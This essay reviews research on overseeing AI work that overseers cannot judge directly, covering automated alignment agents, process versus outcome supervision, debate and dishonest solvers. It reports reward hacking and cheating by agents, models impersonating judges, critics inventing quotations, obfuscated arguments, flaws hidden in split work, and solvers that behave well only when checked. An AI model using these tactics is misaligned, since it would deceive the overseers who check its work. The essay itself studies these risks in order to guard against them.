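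The legitimate methods transferred unevenly. The researchers applied the two best ideas from the chat task to new tasks, changing only their settings. The better one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at code. When the researchers tried one of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, it produced no significant improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted it poorly, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models they were developed on.

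### The August follow-up

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten new problems, such as reducing deception or flattery in small models. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. This time the agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret, rejected methods that damaged general ability, and had another AI check the code for rule-breaking.

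For all ten problems, the agents' best method improved on the untrained model on the secret benchmark. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the problems, the researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

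Agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Teams that explored more widely did not score higher either, which seems to conflict with the April result. For flattery, 98% of the methods used the same basic technique, and for power-seeking 95% did, in both cases following the main published work. Copying the leading approach may be sensible when the literature already contains a good one, as it did for these well-studied problems. In two extra runs that accepted only unusual methods, the winning method did much better in a separate behavioural audit for power-seeking but worse for flattery.

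The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. However, the researchers note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same automated audit used to measure the 65%, so some of that gain may not carry over to other tests.

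## When no single overseer can judge the answer

Anthropic's researchers could rank their agents' methods in August because they had a benchmark the agents never saw. Many important problems have no such test, and the person in charge can neither do the work nor judge it. Contests and task decomposition both give that person some help, but each requires trusting something different.

In a contest, the overseer judges the outcome, so they must be able to test the result but don't have to follow how a solver worked. Decomposition shifts oversight to the process. The overseer must trust how the problem was split, how the parts were checked and how they fit together, but doesn't have to test the whole answer.

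AI researchers make the same distinction when they train models. *Outcome supervision* rewards a model for its final answer, and *process supervision* rewards it for each step. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) gives the James Webb Space Telescope as an example of trusting a process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought prefers process supervision partly because it can apply to policy, long-range forecasts and AI safety research, where outcomes arrive late or never. Process supervision also leaves no outcome measure for an AI system to game.

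In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) suggest, as a general rule, judging work by its outcome when a reliable and complete measure exists, and by its process otherwise. Computer chip design is their example of a case that favours outcomes, because anyone can measure a chip's size and power use, but only an expert in chip layout could judge each design decision.

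### Factored cognition

Process oversight needs pieces of work small enough to check. *Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that hard thinking can be divided into such pieces. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 very fast assistants who are equally capable and also limited to 15 minutes each. If each of those assistants has 100 assistants of their own, the answer draws on 10,101 people and about 2,525 hours of thought.

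In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes an ideal version in which a person can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. One commenter applies this to a mathematical conjecture. The first copy can't prove it but could if it had three smaller results, so it passes each one to another copy, which may divide it again.

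Another commenter asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions of the level below. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, but added that most people are less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Such a tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, so they disagreed about whether people can pass on understanding through so many short handoffs. Ought's relay trials, in which players used up their turns reading, lend some support to the commenter's doubt.

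Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned the idea into a training method:

1. A person splits a question into subquestions.
2. Copies of the current model answer them.
3. The person combines the answers.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, and the cycle starts again with the improved model.

"Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts" tested iterated amplification, which trains a model by splitting hard problems into easier ones. The tests used five kinds of algorithmic puzzle, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. But a hand-written program split the puzzles, so the experiment couldn't show whether people can split real problems. The finished model may also solve a problem quite differently from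 how a person divided it, so an overseer can't assume that it still follows those steps.

Ought later tested whether people could check an argument in pieces. Each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, without the review or the other steps. They caught some of the invalid arguments by spotting an implausible step. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), a project on answering scientific questions with language models, also checked individual steps, but it acknowledges that its developers always had the correct answer available, so they could tell when a division was working. An overseer who needs process supervision doesn't have the correct answer to compare against.

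### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision on school arithmetic problems. One model learned from final answers alone, and another learned to imitate complete human solutions. Human raters then looked for mistakes in solutions that had reached the right answer.

| Supervision | Wrong final answer | Right answer with a faulty step, as a share of right answers | Right answer with a faulty step, as a share of all problems |
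|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 23.5% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| Process | 22.3% | 11.4% | 8.9% |
| Outcome, with a reward model choosing among 96 samples | 16.6% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| Process, with a reward model choosing among 96 samples | 14.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

*Results from Uesato and colleagues. The last column follows from the other two. The first two rows use the most common of 96 answers.*

Outcome supervision did nearly as well as process supervision on final answers and needed only a few words of human labelling per problem. An overseer who checked only the answers would have missed the faulty reasoning. The raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. In the third row, the 12.4% would be 2.1% if both raters had to agree that there was a mistake, and 22.8% if one rater was enough. The last row's figures would be 0.5% and 6.5%, so process supervision does better by either standard.

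*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) also found that process supervision produced better reward models than outcome supervision at every amount of data it tested. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that learning from outcomes need not be fundamentally harder. If the training data cover enough of the relevant situations, the extra data needed grows only polynomially with the number of steps. They suspect that any gap in practice comes from the algorithms. However, their result assumes outcome rewards, which an overseer who can't judge outcomes can't provide.

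Recent experiments disagree about how much outcome training harms reasoning. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 40 tasks. They measured how much its answer changed when they cut its written reasoning short, and whether another model could recover the answer from the reasoning alone. Training made the reasoning matter less to the answer on 19 tasks and made it harder to verify on 17. By the end of training, the model's answer on 18 tasks was effectively fixed before it started reasoning. Adding rewards for useful and clear reasoning fixed much of this without lowering accuracy.

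The audit in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) is more encouraging. It covered about 89,000 steps from a model rewarded only for correct answers to logic problems, and 94.6% of the steps followed logically. Still, an average solution had about 50 steps, so nearly three of them didn't follow. In 10.6% of the solutions, the earlier steps failed to support the final answer, even though those answers were all correct.

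### A proof that a computer can check

Formal mathematics avoids this problem. A seeker can post an unproved conjecture and ask for a long proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference.

The seeker could safely take entries from anonymous solvers, including dishonest ones. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement meant what mathematicians intended and that the proof added no assumptions, but the solver's reputation and methods wouldn't matter. The proof contains all its own steps, so testing the outcome also tests the reasoning. The seeker could take a million entries without worrying that a wrong one would pass by luck.

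Proofs in ordinary language are harder to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a model to mark them 0, 0.5 or 1, using marks from mathematicians. At first they based the reward on the mark, not the reasons for it, so the model could earn a full reward for giving a bad proof the right mark even if it invented the faults it listed. They then added a second model to check whether the faults were real, which raised the average quality score of the marking model's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96.

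### A transport plan that takes ten years to judge

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transport system. The city could learn which kinds of design work best by studying long-term results, but each new result would take ten years. If it ran a contest instead, the judges would have to rank the designs by how good they looked. Solvers would then have a reason to make optimistic forecasts and leave out awkward details. As with an over-optimised reward model, more entries could make the winner worse.

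The city would also see results only from the design it built. It could never find out whether a rejected design would have done better, so the judges would learn little about their mistakes, even over a series of contests. If a plan to keep a powerful AI system safe failed, the first clear evidence might come too late to try another.

A judge can also choose correctly for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) finds that AI models often pick the better of two responses but give a flawed critique. They rarely reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, because there are so many possible answers. A judge who picked the better of two transport plans might likewise have misunderstood both.

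Decomposition helps the city make this comparison. Christiano and colleagues split it into usefulness, costs and risks, and then split those further. To judge costs, for example, someone can look up what similar projects cost and estimate how this one differs. The division can be inefficient as long as it produces a better judgement than one person could make unaided.

Checking an answer step by step can still miss what nobody thought to include. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models that learned to judge final results also got better at finding the first wrong step. The improvement was smaller for AI agents' work than for mathematics, because agents often fail by leaving out an action or gathering too little evidence. Similarly, every step in a transport plan may be correct even though the plan ignores a hospital that is about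 to open.

Process supervision also doesn't entirely stop solvers from trying to look good. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people rate each action on its own merits, a system gains nothing by tampering with later results. But it can still gain by persuading whoever rates the current step. Learned step-checkers have a similar weakness. *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) tested two of them and found that lucky guesses scored about as well as sound solutions. Dividing a plan helps only if the overseer can judge the pieces better than the whole.

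### Splitting until each piece has a test

One possible fix is to keep splitting the problem until each piece has an objective test, then hold a contest for each piece. InnoCentive's clients did something similar when they posted single steps from larger research programmes. The city could ask solvers to forecast next year's passengers on one bus route, wait a year, and pay the most accurate solver.

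*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the idea to AI training. It replaces learned judges of each step with automatic checks based on the kind of input and output the step should have. These checks are harder to fool than a learned judge, but they may test only the form of an answer. For example, a check could confirm that a step produced a date but not that the date was right.

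The parts that have no test limit the whole plan's chance of success. If a plan has ten necessary parts, and two of them depend on independent judgements that each have a 70% chance of being right, the plan has at most a 49% chance of success. Contests for the other eight can't raise that limit. Someone who forecasts next year's passenger numbers well may be no better than others at forecasting ten years ahead. No test can settle how much present disruption is worth accepting for cheaper travel later.

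Easy tests can also distract from important questions. A city that pays for accurate passenger forecasts will get plenty of work on passenger numbers, and perhaps much less on whether the new line divides a neighbourhood. Ought warns of a related risk in AI systems made from separate parts. Once developers have a measure for the whole system, they can usually improve its score by adjusting all the parts together, but people may then no longer be able to understand or check what each part does.

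### Letting rivals find the flaws

An overseer who can't tell whether a plan is good may still recognise a mistake that someone else points out, such as a transport plan counting the same passengers twice. A seeker could therefore hold one contest for plans and another for objections to them, much as TopCoder paid programmers to break one another's code and the Alignment Research Center looked for counterexamples.

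In *debate*, a method that AI safety researchers proposed in 2018, capable AI systems argue about an answer before a weaker judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a short form of it on programming and logic problems. One model answered, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged the answer. The critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but made no significant difference for the other two. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of argument brought no additional improvement.

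Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used debate to train a model on mathematics problems. They rewarded the model for convincing a weaker judge that its answer was right, and rewarded a critic for convincing the judge that it was wrong. They kept the correct answers out of the debate training and used them only to measure the results.

| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
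|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Rewards for correct answers | 77.3% |

*Results from Kenton and colleagues.*

The critic recovered about 45% of what the model lost by training without correct answers, and it kept accuracy from falling as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

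The critic also learned tricks. With no word limit, it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the other side reply helped in that case. Kenton and colleagues think critics will usually learn to exploit the judge unless restricted. They haven't shown that debate works where nobody can check the truth.

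Debate can also fail when a dishonest side chooses how to split the question. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. The dishonest debater divides the question into many hard subclaims, and the opponent knows that one must be false but can't find it. If one of a hundred subclaims is false and the opponent has to guess which, the dishonest debater goes uncaught 99% of the time.

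In the proposed solution, the opponent estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and the first debater must find one whose estimate is clearly wrong. This works only for arguments that don't depend on tiny changes in the estimates. If a conclusion needs a hundred independent subclaims to be true, it has a 90% chance of being true when each subclaim is 99.9% likely, but only a 37% chance when each is 99% likely. A long, careful safety argument could easily be that sensitive to the estimates. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) offers a newer method and proves that, for each problem, no method can do better without further assumptions about how people judge.

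*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even a debate that reaches the right verdict using only true statements can steer how the overseer interprets the evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tries to limit this kind of influence when a person consults a single AI adviser. The person accepts an answer only if it passes specific checks, however persuasive the adviser is. If a false claim has at most a 50% chance of passing each check, it has less than a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent ones. But finding ten such checks may be hard for a transport plan.

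### Treating agreement as evidence

The overseer could also ask several solvers and trust an answer they agree on. Suppose nine solvers answer a yes-or-no question, each has a 90% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent. If they all agree, the chance that they are all wrong is less than one in 300 million.

If there is also a 10% chance that the question contains a trap that fools everybody, a unanimous answer is wrong about 22% of the time. Adding solvers raises this error rate, because ordinary mistakes make unanimity less likely when there is no trap, while a trap always produces it. With 30 solvers, a unanimous answer is wrong about 72% of the time.

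Repeated checks by one AI model are especially likely to share mistakes. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts from their judge on every answer, yet the model trained without a critic still learned to fool it. Shao and colleagues searched for proofs that passed 64 checks by their model. If each check had an independent 20% chance of catching a flaw, fewer than one flawed proof in a million would pass all 64, but a kind of flaw that the model never recognises would pass every time. The researchers therefore had mathematicians assess the best proofs, which earned 118 of 120 points on a university competition.

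Disagreement is often more useful to an overseer than agreement. If two solvers give incompatible forecasts for the same bus route, at least one must be wrong, so the overseer knows where to look for an error. Solvers with different training and methods are more likely to disagree in ways that expose a shared assumption.

### When a solver is dishonest

A dishonest solver can hide a flaw in otherwise good work. Suppose someone enters a programming contest with excellent code that misbehaves on one input in a billion. A million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. The entry might well win, and collecting additional honest entries wouldn't help unless one of them scored higher.

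Reading the solver's explanation may not help either. Yu and colleagues' model often wrote reasoning that had little effect on its answer, without intending to deceive. A solver who did want to deceive could give a sound explanation for the visible part of the work and leave out the rest.

Splitting the work makes some attacks harder because each solver controls less of the result. But pieces that are reasonable on their own can be harmful together. For example, one part of a program might record everything a user types, to help engineers diagnose faults, and another might send those records to an outside company for storage. A reviewer could approve each part and miss that together they send users' passwords to the company.

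An overseer can make such a combination harder to plan by randomly assigning the pieces to solvers who can't communicate. This protects less well against copies of one AI model, which might all make the same choices without communicating. It also fails if a dishonest solver designs the split, since that solver can put the two halves of a flaw in different pieces. The overseer therefore needs someone other than its designer to check the split, and someone to examine how the finished parts interact.

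Rewards can sometimes overcome dishonest instructions. Kenton and colleagues told a model to give wrong answers, but training gradually taught it to ignore the instruction because it could win more easily by solving the problems correctly. They call this a relatively mild test. A solver that behaved well whenever it expected a check would have earned the same rewards.
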